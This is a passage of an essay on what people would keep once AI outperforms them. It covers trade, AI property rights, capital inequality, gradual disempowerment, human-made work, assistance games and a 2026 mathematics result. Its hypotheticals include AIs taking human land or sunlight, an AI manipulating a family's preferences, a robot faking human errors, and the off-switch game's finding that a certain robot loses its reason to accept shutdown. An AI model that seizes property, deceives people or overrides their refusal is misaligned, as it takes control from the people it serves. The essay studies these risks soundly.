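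In Thompson's terms, Yudkowsky is saying that *s* would exceed *T*. This is a correct criticism of Ricardo's theorem, which doesn't rule that out. Yudkowsky doesn't calculate what people's work would be worth, though, and if people had some ability that the AI couldn't easily reproduce, trade with them might still be worth as much to it as the sunlight. But such an ability is hard to find if the AI outperforms people at everything.

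Yudkowsky's argument also depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight rather than settling for a few gigawatts. He expects this because an AI that gives up easily is less useful and less profitable, so companies will keep building more persistent ones, even if one company stops.

Several replies in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay argue from what the AI might want instead of from trade. One commenter cites the researcher Paul Christiano's view that a superintelligence might care about people a little, and points out that Arnault gives large sums to charity. Another puts the total at about 0.1% of his wealth. If an AI spent the same share of its income on people, that would cover Earth's sunlight two million times over. A third commenter notes that people would be asking only to keep something they already have, which seems easier to grant than a gift.

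These replies show that a very small amount of concern could be enough for an AI to spare Earth, and that Arnault is a poor example of someone who gives nothing away. They don't show that an AI would have that concern, and Yudkowsky claims only that the size of the solar system doesn't create it. Once an AI had the rest of the solar system, it would give up almost nothing by sparing Earth. At the beginning, though, nearly all its energy and materials would come from Earth, and an AI that cared only a little might not be willing to give up so much.

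### When the strong neither rob nor buy

People might also keep their land but find that AI systems have stopped dealing with them. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives this outcome from a model of how money circulates. Each agent, human or AI, spends a fixed share of its money on its own products and on those of every other agent, and tries to maximize its long-run benefit per period.

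In this model, buying from another agent is worthwhile only if a dollar spent on its products brings at least twice the benefit of a dollar spent on one's own. If two agents spend everything on each other's products, each holds half the money on average. If one starts buying only from itself while the other keeps buying from it, it eventually collects all the money. Both sides must get this twofold benefit for trade to be worthwhile, and even then both refusing to trade remains a stable outcome. The report trade would not meet this condition at any price. For a payment of *m* designs, the person gets *m* times what they could make alone and the AI side gets 2/*m* times what it gives up, and these can't both be 2 or more.

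Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI agents and two less capable humans, and assume that every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either human. The AIs have no reason to buy from the humans. The humans would get more for their money from the AIs, but they would never earn that money back and would eventually run out. So in every stable outcome, the humans buy only from each other or themselves and gain nothing from the AIs.

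This result depends on unusual assumptions. The amount of money never changes, each agent always keeps the same spending pattern, and nobody discounts the future, so the years of cheap goods that humans could enjoy before their money ran out count for nothing. Each seller also offers a buyer a fixed benefit per dollar, whatever is for sale and however much of it the buyer already has. This rules out comparative advantage, since a seller can't be better value for reports than for designs, and it prevents humans from winning customers by cutting their prices. In the four-cent hour example, by contrast, a report cost one cent whoever wrote it, so a client lost nothing by buying from the person.

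Cai and colleagues plan to add discounting, different kinds of products and a growing money supply, any of which could change the result. But the model's details don't affect their point that people can't keep buying from AI systems that never buy from them, unless they have income besides their work or something left to sell.

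## Whether property rules would protect people who produce nothing

Some people already live without selling their work. A retired teacher draws a pension, a landlord collects rent, and a shareholder receives dividends. If AI did all the work, everyone might live like this, on income from land, shares and buildings. They could do so without a comparative advantage or any talent that AI lacked, but they would depend on the AI systems and one another to keep respecting their property.

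A single AI strong enough to take people's land would have little reason to respect their ownership of it, though many AIs that owned property themselves might have more reason to.

### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes that AIs with lasting goals of their own should be free to earn wages, make contracts and own whatever people can own. Salib and Goldstein propose similar rights, but they expect AIs to keep the peace because the AIs will want to buy human labour. Assadi's argument is meant to work even if people live entirely on income from property.

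All the private property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they don't seize the property mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next. Owners who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, so there would be less to buy, even for the people who took Alaska's wealth.

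AIs might respect human property if there were many of them with different abilities. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Assadi imagines a world in which the least capable AIs still have jobs but people don't. As AI improves, these weaker AIs will become obsolete too and, like people, have savings but nothing to contribute. If AIs have by then made it normal to rob the unproductive, the weaker AIs will lose their savings. They therefore have a reason to defend human property while their work is still needed. Even an AI that expects to stay the best might hold back from taking human property, because the others could refuse to work for it.

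How strong this motive would have to be depends on how much people own. Suppose people own 5% of all wealth, and the AIs would divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI would become 5.3% richer. If the theft also created a risk that an AI would later lose everything, that AI would come out ahead on average only if the risk was below 5%. The break-even risk always equals the share that people own, so a smaller share is less tempting to take.

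Delay, however, raises the break-even risk. If the AI expects to become obsolete in ten years and has a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the later loss counts for only about a third as much, and the break-even risk becomes 14%. Damage to the wider economy would lower it. But the calculation assumes that robbing people would make AIs less safe from one another, which Assadi's interviewer doubted.

### Where AIs might draw the line

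Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, objected that AIs could tell productive owners from unproductive ones. Property rights encourage people to work and invest, but robbing someone who produces nothing doesn't discourage production. AIs could stop protecting unproductive owners' property while still protecting that of every working AI.

Assadi answers that working AIs expect to become unproductive themselves. But AIs may stay productive if they or their owners can keep upgrading them. Assadi asks why people couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thinks that would be harder, because engineers can design an AI to be easy to modify, but nobody designed the human brain.

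The arrangement resembles a state pension, in which workers support the retired and expect later workers to do the same for them. It can work without affection between generations, but each generation must expect another to follow. Filan suggests that AI might reach a point where nothing is left to improve. The last AIs would have no successors to fear, so they could rob everyone before them. Earlier AIs that foresaw this would have less reason to be generous, much as cooperation in repeated trades breaks down when both sides know which trade is the last. Assadi thinks such an end point is very distant, and adds that changes in fashion and in how companies are organised could keep making AIs obsolete after engineering was complete. Not knowing when the end point would come would also help sustain the arrangement.

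AIs might also agree on a rule that has nothing to do with usefulness, such as that AIs can own property and people can't. An obsolete AI would be safe under that rule. Assadi describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that each party keeps to because it expects the others to, and considers three others that AIs might switch to:

- **Property for one superintelligence.** An AI that outgrew everyone else very quickly would need nobody's trust. Assadi gives a 5–10% chance to the kind of runaway software improvement that could produce one, and accepts that property rights would not help in that case.
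- **Property for AIs that coordinate far better than people.** Assadi replies that AIs will still have secrets and will still struggle to bind their future selves. Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it leaves his cart alone.
- **Property for AIs as such.** Assadi sees no reason why the dividing line should run between AIs and people, especially after years in which both have worked in the same organisations.

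The ice-cream seller is a weak example, since he is protected by a state that Amazon couldn't defeat. Assadi is too hasty about the last rule, because a line between AIs and people would be easy to recognise and every AI would be on the safe side of it. Doubt that the others would stop at that line might still deter AIs. Assadi cites Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler and didn't object to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident when the regime extended it to Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

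The threat of a strike by weaker AIs has a similar difficulty. Filan imagines that the best AIs do 60% of the work and weaker ones do 40%. If the weaker AIs refused to work after an attack on people, the best ones could seize the weaker AIs' computers and use them to run more copies of themselves. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could destroy the computers first, and that small models might remain the cheapest choice for simple jobs. Both regard the security of the computers as an open question.

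Filan also worries that a single theft could set off others. He suggests that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of trying to seize people's property. If 200 AIs each had that chance independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would try. The rule could survive if the others punished the thief, as Assadi hopes. It might also erode without collapsing, if AIs took only a tenth of human property. Assadi doesn't rule out such losses, and puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% with AI property rights and perhaps twice that without them.

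It is also unclear why a company would pay to train an AI that kept its own wages. Assadi suggests that companies would train AIs to hand over part of their earnings willingly, or would have a legal claim to a share. Filan points out that a company that could train an AI to do so willingly could presumably also train it to respect people directly. Assadi agrees, but expects the values of later AIs to drift from those of the first AIs, and wants property rights in place by then.

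### What the historical cases show

Assadi's main example of the damage done by confiscation is war communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned grain between 1918 and 1921. Industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two-thirds, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their population. Russia was also coming out of one war and fighting another, so confiscation can't account for all of this. Because the Bolsheviks were taking grain from the peasants who grew it, the collapse is good evidence that robbing producers is ruinous, but much weaker evidence that robbing owners who produce nothing would be.

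One of Assadi's examples of restraint has the same problem. According to Chinese accounts, some Mongols wanted to kill the Chinese they had conquered and use the land as pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, argued successfully for taxing the farmers instead, so the farmers survived because they produced something to tax. Assadi's better examples are royal families who kept land and titles under foreign rule, such as the Aztec royals who became Spanish nobles and the rulers of Hyderabad, who kept theirs throughout British rule. These families lived on what they owned, but they also made the conquered territory easier to govern.

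Tasmania is the hardest case for Assadi. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population seems to have lost many technologies, though scholars dispute how many. British settlers arrived around 1800 and found no central authority to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in scattered fighting, and the colonial government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where the community dwindled. Some descendants remain, many through the children Tasmanian women had with seal hunters.

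Assadi argues that people and AIs would differ from this case because their abilities would start out closer and they would share a system of property. If AI goes on to outperform people at everything, the first difference disappears, and only the shared system is left to protect people.

The history of the Cherokees suggests that sharing a system may not be enough to protect a weaker group's property. They had treaties with the United States, took up modern farming and set up a government modelled on the American one. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and the removal policy introduced by President Andrew Jackson eventually forced most of them to move to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi calls this irrational, because tribes further west learned not to trust American promises and fought harder. But the fear of being next spread among other tribes, not among the settlers, who evidently trusted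 their own titles to the Cherokee land they took. If AIs made a similar distinction between themselves and people, confiscating people's property might worry nobody whose opinion mattered to the AIs.

### Hume's weaker creatures

In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagines a rational species living among us that is so weak in body and mind that it can't resist us, or even make us feel its resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently. But we would owe them no justice, and they could have no property that we had to respect: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." If people were that weak compared with AIs, people would keep their homes only as long as the AIs allowed it.

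Hume reaches this conclusion because he thinks justice exists only for its usefulness. Secure property encourages work, and reliable promises make trade possible. When one side can take anything from the other without inconvenience, property rules between them serve no purpose.

Assadi's argument challenges the part about inconvenience. Even if AIs had nothing to fear from people, they might have reason to fear other AIs. Hume allows for such divisions among the strong when he writes that men acting together could keep women from owning anything, but that women commonly break up the alliance and gain a share of the rights. In his other, less hopeful human example, superiority over American Indians tempted Europeans to drop all restraints of justice "and even of humanity", so the gentleness that Hume says the strong owe the weak did not protect the Indians either.

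David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) treats moral rules as limits that rational, self-interested agents would accept because each does better when everyone accepts them. Gauthier also argues that nobody may improve their bargaining position beforehand by making others worse off, which would rule out seizing people's land before negotiating with them. But agents have reason to accept that limit because they expect to benefit from cooperating, and an AI that expected to gain nothing from people would not have that reason. Gauthier accepts that animals and people born with the most severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage.

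Many philosophers think this implication shows what is wrong with the theory. In a 1990 article on justice as reciprocity, Allen Buchanan argues that a being's claim to justice can depend on its needs and capacities, regardless of whether it can help or harm others. Someone who robs an unconscious patient wrongs the patient, even if the patient will never wake up and could never have retaliated. By the same reasoning, an AI that took people's homes would wrong them no matter how weak or unproductive they were.

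Buchanan's argument seems a better account of what the strong owe the weak, but it doesn't predict what the strong will do. An AI that cared about acting rightly might be persuaded by it, but one that cared only about paperclips could understand it fully and still take the land. Moral standing could therefore protect people if AIs have good values, whereas Assadi's argument is meant for AIs whose values their makers got wrong.

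### Who would own what

AIs might also never own anything, because they stay obedient and people own them. The danger would then come from other people. Property rules would not protect someone with no job and no savings, because that person would have no property to protect.

Philip Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, ask who the owners would be if machines did all the work and labour's share of income fell towards zero. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022, 42% held no shares. The Gini coefficient measures such inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything:

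| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Highest national income figure on record (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US holdings of publicly traded shares | Above 0.9 |

If all income came from wealth and every kind of wealth earned the same return, American income would become about as unequal as American wealth is now. Trammell and Patel expect even more inequality, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes. A modest house near Kansas City is no use for making chips or robots, and land is cheap enough that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The biggest gains would probably go to owners of companies, especially young private ones that most people can't invest in. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

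The gap could then keep growing. At present, when the rich save and invest in more machines, there are too few workers to use them, so extra machines are worth less and wages rise. This partly offsets the widening gap, but the offset disappears once machines can run without workers. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 10% a year and the other by 8%, because the first family saves more or has access to better investments. The first family would be about six times as rich after a century and about 39 times as rich after two.

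Today a family that loses its money can start again by working, and a poor country can grow quickly by giving its workers better equipment. Neither would be possible if human work earned almost nothing. Trammell and Patel argue that a family that spent its capital would hardly ever recover, and that each country's initial stock of capital would roughly fix how rich it stayed relative to the others.

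A family can grow richer even as inequality rises. If the economy grew a hundredfold and the family's share of income fell to a tenth of what it had been, its income would still be ten times as high. But a family with no share would gain nothing from the growth unless someone gave it money.

Trammell and Patel therefore recommend a steep, progressive tax on capital, and think little else would limit inequality. The tax would have to be international, because capital moves easily. With returns of 100% a year, an investor with equal holdings in two countries could put all new investment in the one with lower taxes and have twice as much there within a year. A tax on land and minerals would avoid this problem, since they can't be moved abroad, but natural resources earn too little of the world's income for such a tax to limit inequality by itself.

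Economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both the prediction that labour's share will go to zero and the claim that a global capital tax is the only real remedy. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in *AI and the Human Condition*, also doubts the scenario. According to Slashdot's summary, *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds it contradictory to imagine AI dominant enough to do everything while property law stays as stable as it is now. Such dominant AI and stable property law could coexist if the AIs were obedient or if Assadi were right, but Trammell and Patel's forecast needs one of those conditions to hold. If AIs ignored property law, someone who owned shares in a robot company would be no more secure than someone who owned only a family home.

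### Why a state would support people it didn't need

People without property would have to rely on transfers, usually from a government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments look after their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because states have needed people to run the economy, pay taxes and serve in the army. That need gave states reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police who will follow orders, and some of them may refuse to fire on a crowd.

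Companies depend on people in a similar way. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and they can spend mainly because they earn wages. If AI did the work, businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people wanted. Governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits and use machines to enforce their decisions. People as a whole could lose their influence even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

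Redistribution could keep people comfortable, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it moves the problem from the economy to the state. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably willing to pay. If it is funded by AI profits and pays its citizens an income, it can pressure them by threatening to stop the payments. Companies that profited from AI could also use their wealth to influence elections and public opinion, which would make the payments harder to defend.

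Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares this future with countries that depend on oil revenue. The government of such a country relies less on its people, so it gains less from educating them or keeping them healthy. Drago and Laine expect the same incentives to be stronger for states and companies that depend on income from AI, because AI would replace people's work as well as their taxes.

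The evidence from oil states is disputed. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner (2021) find large differences between regions and substantial evidence against the idea that oil harms democracy. They also warn that studies claiming to find such harm don't reliably replicate one another. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using data going back to 1800, had earlier concluded that oil does not harm democracy. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross re-examined their data and found that this might be true before the 1970s, but that oil wealth has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They attribute the change to governments taking oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies.

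If they are right, the danger from AI depends partly on who receives the profits. A country that bought its AI services from abroad might collect little of the income that would free its government from relying on its citizens, though its citizens might receive little either. The oil studies mostly concern dictatorships that failed to become democracies, not established democracies that stopped being democratic. Norway has a great deal of oil and has stayed democratic. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* warns against drawing lessons from Norway and the Congo, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so their history may understate what a state could do if it didn't need them.

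In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a more general criticism. He argues that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* include the forces that make people's position worse but leave out those that would counteract them. People who see their influence slipping can organise, strike, vote for restrictions or refuse to use the technology. Jedlička expects serious social conflict to begin before AI reaches its full abilities, because people react to what they think is coming. This makes it less likely that people would gradually lose power without resisting, but it doesn't establish that they would win. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers, so resistance would have the best chance early on.

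Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts, because high taxes would no longer discourage work and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They also think people who aren't needed for production can still have power if they can cause enough destruction. This threat could force the rich to share, but it would be a dangerous basis for a political system and might not last. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and automated forces to make unrest much easier to predict and suppress.

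These arguments favour giving people assets of their own over promising them an income from the state. The remedies in *The Intelligence Curse* include building AI systems that answer to individual users and giving everyone a share of control over the AI economy. Trammell and Patel likewise say that only redistributing capital itself would keep economic power widely spread. A government could confiscate people's assets, just as it could stop their payments, but it would have to break a rule that also protected richer owners. This is Assadi's argument applied to people. Distributing the assets would be easier while the government still needed people's work and taxes.

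A one-time handout of shares might not last, since anyone who sold theirs and spent the money would have no wages to buy more with. Trammell and Patel suggest the law might have to limit how quickly people could spend the assets that they and their descendants would depend on.

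## Work for which being human matters

People who live on rent or dividends may spend some of that money on other people's work. A couple might want a human band at their wedding even if machines played better. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. People would be hired for these jobs because they are human, although machines would do the work better and more cheaply.

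Nostalgic jobs can last even if people are no better than machines at anything, but only if customers can tell a person from a machine, still prefer the person when the machine has an equal or better record, and have enough income to pay.

### Why human work might become expensive

Economist Alex Imas, who also worked on *Organizing Intelligence*, uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on a person having provided them. Imas's *What will be scarce?* compares the sector's prospects with what happened after machines took over farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. People eat more, but food takes a smaller share of their budgets, so money and workers moved into manufacturing and later into services. Imas cites estimates that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts and changes in relative prices about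 a quarter. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell gives a simple model of how far this could go. A person's satisfaction depends on machine-made goods, *K*, and human-made goods, *L*:

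*u* = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human-made goods never more than 1. Each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. Suppose the supply of human-made goods stays at 1 unit per person while machines make more and more of everything else. Since prices depend on what the last unit adds, spending shifts towards the goods that stay scarce:

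| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human-made goods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

In the last row, human-made goods provide only about 6% of people's satisfaction. People spend nearly all their money on these goods because they already have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing.

Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because the model treats everything machines make as a single good whose supply keeps growing. If the supply of 7Up grew without limit while the supply of Coke stayed fixed, Coke would take a growing share of spending on soft drinks. But companies invented other drinks, and Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%. Similarly, an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses and yurts they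 wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers, but people invented cars and smartphones. Wages in the whole American arts, entertainment and recreation sector now come to less than 0.6% of GDP.

Time is another obstacle. A roofer's customer can do something else while the roofer works, but a concert takes up the listener's evening. In a second version of the model, *L* is the share of people's time they spend on human-made things and *N* is the quality of machine-made ones:

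*u* = (1 − *L*) × *N*(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + *L*

Once *N*(1 − e⁻ᴷ) exceeds 1, the best choice of *L* is zero. People would then turn down even a free human concert, because they would rather spend the evening on something a machine made.

Imas replies that Trammell is asking about labour's share of all income in the very long run, and that this share may well fall. His own claim is that spending and jobs will move towards the relational sector as other goods get cheap. He notes that education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. But much of the demand for these workers exists because machines can't yet run a classroom or bathe a patient, so the figure doesn't show how many customers would pay extra for a person once machines could do the work.

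Trammell, commenting under Imas's essay, also objects to predicting future spending from what rich people buy today. Rich and poor households today choose from the same goods, but future households will also choose from goods that don't exist yet. This seems right, so human work is unlikely to keep a large share of spending indefinitely. A small share could still pay good wages if total spending grew enough.

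### What buyers pay for

Starbucks has had the technology to replace its baristas for years, and Imas reports that it tried to run its shops with fewer workers and more automation. It then hired more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said customers stayed longer because of handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats. An automated shop could also offer ceramic cups and better seats, so the case doesn't establish how much customers cared about the barista.

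Experiments can isolate the effect better. Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical product after learning that a random group of others could not buy it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anyone, and because the exclusion was random, it gave them no reason to think the product was better.

Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid on art prints, varying how much AI they said had contributed. People valued human-made art 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many. For AI-generated art, the increase was 21%. Imas thinks buyers see AI work as reproducible however few copies the seller promises.

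The 44% and 21% measure how much exclusivity adds to the value of each kind of print, not how much more a buyer would pay for a human-made print than for an identical AI one. Even the AI print gained value from being exclusive, so people aren't the only source of scarcity. The experiments are reasonable evidence that buyers care who made something, but they provide little evidence about how many people could earn a living from that preference.

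Chess offers stronger evidence that people can stay interested in human work even after machines fully surpass it. Engines beat every human player, and human help no longer makes them noticeably stronger. Yet in late 2022 the New York Times reported that chess was more popular than at any time since the 1972 world championship. The economist Daniel Susskind explains in *What will remain for people to do* that spectators enjoy watching people push human limits. They would therefore find a race between two humanoid robots much less exciting than one between the best human athletes.

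A few chess players can entertain millions of viewers, so the game's popularity creates few jobs. A preference for human nurses or private tutors would create far more jobs, because each nurse or tutor can serve only a few people at a time.

### Restrepo's therapist

Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer humans if AI were good enough. He imagines a system that does everything the world's best therapists do, knows the client perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist, and whether parents would refuse better treatment for a sick child because it lacked "the human touch".

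In Restrepo's model, a preference for human workers only raises the compute needed to match a person's work. The preference raises wages, but the cost of that compute still limits them. Suppose clients value an hour with a human therapist as much as 50 hours with an AI therapist, and AI time costs $1 an hour. The human therapist can then charge up to $50 an hour.

This argument is persuasive when clients mainly want to feel better, but weaker when they want a person to care about them. Susskind distinguishes understanding someone's emotions, which AI can already do well, from feeling them. A dying patient may want the company of someone who is sad that they are dying. If no machine can give the patient that, no amount of compute is enough, and α is infinite. Restrepo's definition of AGI rules out this possibility by assumption.

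Few preferences for human workers are likely to be absolute. Susskind doesn't expect people to insist on a human doctor or judge no matter how good machines become. He also suggests that tastes could shift in favour of machines, and that listeners might admire a machine's music because the machine could draw on the experience of all humanity.

Customers may also be unable to tell whether a human did the work. Korinek and Juelfs imagine a robot priest that makes small mistakes on purpose so that nobody suspects it. The more people will pay for human work, the more a seller gains by faking it, so customers would need proof that the work is human. Imas lists "provenance certifiers" among the jobs of the future. But a certificate that a therapist is human wouldn't show whether an AI was telling the therapist what to say. Some clients might be happy with that, since they would get both the AI's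 advice and a person's company.

In such cases the person does improve the joint product. A human band makes a wedding better if the couple thinks it does, even if a machine would play fewer wrong notes.

### Where the customers get their money

A taste for human work supports wages only if the people who have it can pay. Suppose people receive an income *C* from property and government payments, and spend a share *s* of all their income on one another's work. The money they spend on human work becomes someone else's income, and that person spends part of it on human work too. Total wages are then

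*sC*/(1 − *s*)

If *C* is $100, wages total $25 when people spend a fifth of their income on human work, and $100 when they spend half. But if *C* is zero, so are wages, because every purchase from a machine takes money out of circulation among people and nothing brings it back.

Human-made work can spread income from people who own assets to people who don't, but it can't replace the owners' income. AI systems with their own money could also become customers, though they have no obvious reason to care whether a person made something. If a few families owned nearly everything, the jobs that existed would depend on their tastes. Korinek and Juelfs warn that wages could still fall below subsistence if too few nostalgic jobs (those where people prefer a human worker) survived.

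### Asking people what they want

Even an AI that can do a task without help needs to know what the task is for. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises this as what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity, θ, that represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and learns from what the person does.

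Because the person and the robot share the reward, the person has reason to teach and the robot has reason to learn. In the researchers' simulations, a robot learned more from a person who chose instructive actions than from one who did the task as well as possible. For example, someone showing a robot how to lay a table might hold up the wrong fork and put it back, which would waste time if they were working alone.

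Suppose an AI is about to extend a family's house and has to choose between a larger kitchen and keeping the garden. The right choice is worth $10,000 more to the family than the wrong one. From what it knows about them, the AI is 70% sure they would be happier with the kitchen. If the family always knows what it wants, asking raises the chance of the right choice from 70% to 100%, which is worth $3,000 on average. The AI should ask if the delay costs less than that.

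People sometimes misjudge what will make them happy. If the AI's guess is right with probability *p*, the family's answer is right with probability *q*, the right choice is worth *V* and the delay costs *c*, asking is worthwhile when

(*q* − *p*)*V* > *c*

| How sure the AI is | Value of asking if the family is always right | Value of asking if the family is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $3,000 | $2,500 |
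| 90% | $1,000 | $500 |
| 97% | $300 | 0 |
| 99% | $100 | 0 |

In the last two rows, a family that is right 95% of the time can't change the AI's decision. If the AI is 97% sure about the kitchen and the family asks for the garden, it still sees a 63% chance that they would be happier with the kitchen, so an AI that cared only about their happiness would build the kitchen anyway.

In this model, people improve the result only while they know their own wishes better than the AI does. They could lose that advantage. For example, many people pay for a gym they never visit, and an AI with access to their diaries and bank statements might have predicted that they wouldn't go.

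But the model also assumes that θ is fixed before anyone asks. A family may argue about the garden for a week and end up with a preference that none of them had at the start. An AI can't discover that preference in advance, though it might predict it. It could also make its prediction come true by persuading the family to like the kitchen, whether or not the kitchen was the better choice, so accurate predictions are weak evidence that an AI serves people well.

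### Who has the right to decide

Knowing what someone wants doesn't give anyone the right to decide for them. A woman may be certain that her brother will accept a job, but she can't sign the contract for him. A surgeon who knows that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask. If pollsters could predict every election, voters would still have reason to vote, because governments have a reason to listen to people who can remove them.

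An assistance game doesn't by itself give people this kind of right. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is unsure what a person wants has reason to let that person switch it off, because the person's decision is evidence of whether the robot's plan is good. That reason disappears once the robot is certain what the person wants. People's authority over a very well-informed AI would therefore need another basis, such as a value the AI holds for its own sake or a rule that someone can enforce.

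Authority can also cost the family money. Suppose the AI is 97% sure about the kitchen, and a rule requires it to do whatever the family says. The chance of the right choice falls from 97% to 95%, which costs the family $200 on average, and the work is delayed. They may find that worthwhile to live in a house they chose themselves. In this case the right to decide benefits the family even though it doesn't improve the extension.

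If the AI has aims of its own, the same right to refuse can improve the result. A builder who earns more from kitchens than from gardens is a poor judge of whether a family needs a bigger kitchen, however well the builder knows them. A family that can refuse is protected even if it sometimes misjudges its own wishes. But a refusal protects people only if the AI accepts it, so they can't rely on consent alone to restrain an AI strong enough to ignore them.

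### Answering for a decision

Some people think a human should pull the trigger of a weapon, sentence a criminal or make a life-or-death medical decision, even if a machine would do it better. Susskind calls these "moral limits" to automation and describes several reasons for them. One is that only a person can be held responsible. Another is solidarity, because a human judge, unlike a machine, shares the defendant's nature.

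Neither reason depends on people making better decisions, unlike the argument that people should decide because they can explain themselves. Susskind thinks AI will defeat that argument early, because doctors who have to justify a diagnosis often appeal to instinct, and a machine may well give a clearer account. He expects any moral limit that takes results into account to fail once AI is good enough. Only the view that results don't matter at all would survive, and its supporters would find it harder to defend as the results improved.

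In the earlier example of a person checking an AI's answers, the AI alone was right in 95% of cases, and giving a person the final say lowered this to 94.65%. In 10,000 criminal trials, that difference would mean 35 more wrong verdicts. Many defendants might accept the extra risk in order to face a human judge, but the 35 who received the wrong verdicts would have a strong complaint. Korinek and Juelfs suggest that well-designed artificial judges could be more humane as well as more accurate, and that insisting on worse human work might come to seem "brutish".

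A court could avoid those errors by having the judge sign whatever the AI decided, but the judge would then take the blame for verdicts they did not reach and could not assess. A person can meaningfully answer for a decision only if they can refuse it and understand it well enough to know when to refuse. That understanding becomes harder to acquire as AI gets further ahead of humans.

### Mathematicians in 2026

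Mathematicians have already faced this. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew, who had prompted the question, and Claude Fable, an AI system whose work had led to the example. Proof-checking programs had confirmed the counterexample by the end of that day.

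Polynomial maps turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture is that if such a map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed as a whole. The counterexample takes three numbers and returns three numbers. It can be reversed near every point, but not as a whole, because three different inputs give the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0).

A mathematician can check the counterexample's formula quickly, but it is surprising that it works. The day after the announcement, Terence Tao pointed out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that about 1,300 coefficients had to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the formula.

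Tao then worked out an explanation that relied on as few unexplained coincidences as possible. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so the map can't be reversed as a whole. But if you know which pair you started with and change the product slightly, you can still tell which factor corresponds to the original linear polynomial, so the map can be reversed nearby.

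The last step is to cut down the space of pairs until it is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space (with complex numbers as coordinates). Tao found by calculation that one kind of cut works, but wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen's *Jacobian Conjecture* explains which terms appear in the formula but not why they have those coefficients.

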